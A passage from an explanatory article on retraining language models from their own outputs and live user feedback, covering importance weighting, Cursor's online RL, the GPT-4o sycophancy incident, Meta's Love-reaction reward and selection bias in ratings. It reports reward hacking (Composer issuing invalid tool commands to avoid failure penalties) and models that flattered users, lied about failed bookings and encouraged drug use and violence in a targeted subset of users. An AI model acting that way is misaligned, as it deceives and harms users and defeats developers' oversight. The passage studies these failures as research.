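| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 206 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 97 | 196% |

Checking the plans was essential. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on all Blocksworld outputs, valid or not, the fifth generation solved only 79 puzzles. Training and testing used the same puzzles, so part of the gain may come from memorized plans that an earlier generation found by luck. But later generations also solved puzzles that needed longer plans, which is harder to explain by luck and memorization.

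Corrêa and colleagues claim that this procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, the reinforcement-learning method behind YouTube's correction. The claim is straightforward when the outputs come from the model being trained, because a training step on the valid ones points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest.

For outputs of an older model, the proof in the appendix brings in importance weights. It rewrites ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning on the current model's outputs, where a valid output y has the effective reward

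(1 − λ) + λ π_old(y | x) / π(y | x)

and λ is the share of training data from the older model. This ratio is old over new, which is the inverse of the weight that corrects a log. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a puzzle has two valid plans. The old model produced the first plan 10% of the time and the current model produces it 1% of the time, while for the second plan the figures are the other way round. The first plan has an effective reward of 5.5 and the second 0.55, although both solve the puzzle. Fine-tuning therefore pulls the current model back towards the old model's habits. Removing that pull would mean multiplying each older output by π/π_old, and the training in the experiment applies no weights.

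The experiment also differs from the proof in its starting model. Each generation begins with the original Qwen model instead of the previous generation's model, so the newest outputs do not come from the model being trained.

Corrêa and colleagues keep only the shortest valid plan for each puzzle, which partly substitutes for importance weights. A short plan that one generation found once replaces a longer plan that several generations repeated, so how often a plan appeared doesn't affect whether it is kept. Keeping several plans per puzzle gave worse results.

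In a public deployment, users would decide which outputs are kept for retraining, by a standard nobody writes down. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this standard acts as a hidden reward, which could conflict with a model's safety training.

### Products retrained on live use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two models that it retrains on data from live use. For both, it collects fresh data instead of correcting old data.

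*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its rewards, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an accepted suggestion earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and showing nothing earns 0.25. The model therefore does best to suggest an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training formula is valid only for actions drawn from the current policy, so after each update the engineers deploy the new model and gather new records, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

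The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two changes gives about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Fresh data does not solve the problem of missing actions, because where the model has stopped making suggestions, its new log contains no evidence that users would now accept them.

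Cursor retrains Composer, its coding agent, in the same way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. A cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. The engineers want nearly all the data to come from the model under training, because older data would make learning harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a live test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

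Fresh data did not protect Composer from faults in the reward. The engineers at first discarded any record in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. An invalid command therefore avoided the penalty for a failed attempt, and training made such commands more common on tasks where failure was likely. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Another part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell until the engineers changed the reward.

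### Accurate estimates of the wrong reward

Importance weights improve the estimate of whatever reward the log contains. Suppose that in the two-item service, item A is a candid reply and item B a flattering one. Users approve of the candid reply 50% of the time and the flattering one 60%, but the candid reply helps them 70% of the time and the flattering one 40%. The first version of the model gives the flattering reply in 10% of cases, so it helps 67% of users.

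With a large log, IPS estimates the approval rates correctly, and the next version of the model always flatters. Approval rises from 51% to 60%, but the share of users who get help falls from 67% to 40%. Without the IPS weights, the reward-weighted rule would take thirteen retrainings to make flattery the more common reply, so when the reward is wrong, the correction leads to the bad outcome sooner.

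OpenAI had a problem of this kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

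The standard tests before launch looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the update. The model writes new replies during OpenAI's reinforcement learning, so outdated propensities are unlikely to have caused the problem. In an earlier post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised remedies that included changes to training and to the model's standing instructions.

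*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the same incentive over repeated retraining. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, who gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained the next model on that feedback. The data therefore always came from the latest model, as at Cursor. The first model was a version of Llama 3 with safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. A booking assistant told users that their booking had succeeded when its tool had failed. A therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

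In a further test, only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Such a change is hard to see in overall figures. If harmful advice raised approval among the 2% from 20% to 90%, approval across all users would rise by only 1.4 percentage points.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking task, though, the model trained on the filtered data replaced lies about the booking with subtle attempts to talk users out of travelling. Language models simulated the users in all of these tests,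 and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic for most people.

Meta has tested a similar reward on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Across ten earlier chatbots, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. The researchers then trained chatbots on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions.

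| Weight on predicted Love | Love reactions per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every reply, most often when the user's messages were confusing or gave no clear instruction. A better estimate of the Love rate would not have prevented this, because saying goodbye really was associated with more Love reactions.

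Ratings of Anthropic's Claude raise a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion, had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. It was above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, which suggests that they had not noticed. The data don't include the same users' ratings of different replies. In a separate test, a standard reward model for training Claude neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such behaviour.

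### Which users give feedback

Only about 0.1% of the replies from Meta's chatbot received a Love reaction, and Han and colleagues counted every other reply as 0. A user who didn't react may have disliked the reply, or may have been satisfied and moved on. An importance weight corrects for the probability that the model wrote the reply, but not for the probability that the user rated it.

Suppose plain replies satisfy more users than warm ones, but satisfied users are four times as likely to rate a warm reply as a plain one. Dissatisfied users rate 5% of replies of either kind.

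| | Plain reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who leave a rating | 1% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies | 8 | 28 |
| Thumbs-down per 1,000 replies | 10 | 15 |
| Positive share of all ratings | 44% | 65% |

The warm reply looks better whether the developers count silence as 0 or leave unrated replies out. Correct propensities do not fix this, because the error comes from which users rate each kind of reply, not from how often the old version wrote it. To remove the error, developers would also have to divide each rating by the probability that a user with that opinion leaves one. They cannot get that probability from the log, because it does not record what silent users thought. For example, the plain reply's 8 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down would also fit a satisfaction rate of 50% if 1.6% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users left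 ratings.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured this problem in a simulation, using GPT-4 scores in place of users' true satisfaction. Depending on the strength of the selection, the plain average of the ratings missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that made only weak assumptions about response rates missed it by 22 to 33 points. A model given approximate response rates came within 4 to 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can estimate these rates from the feedback channel itself, but the plain reply's counts fit two very different satisfaction rates, so an operator would need outside evidence, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

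Selection also affects which requests a model learns to satisfy. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that praise was rare. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. *WildReward* (2026) reports the reverse error, in which users object to justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases from their training data, but this barely reduced the reward model's bias against valid refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

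Retraining can change which conversations users rate. *Who's in Charge?* points out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer reasons to complain about them, so emotional and personal conversations may make up a larger share of the ratings. The average rating can then change even if the quality of every kind of conversation stays the same. Cursor's rewards are less affected because the editor records whether a programmer accepts or keeps an edit, without asking for a rating.
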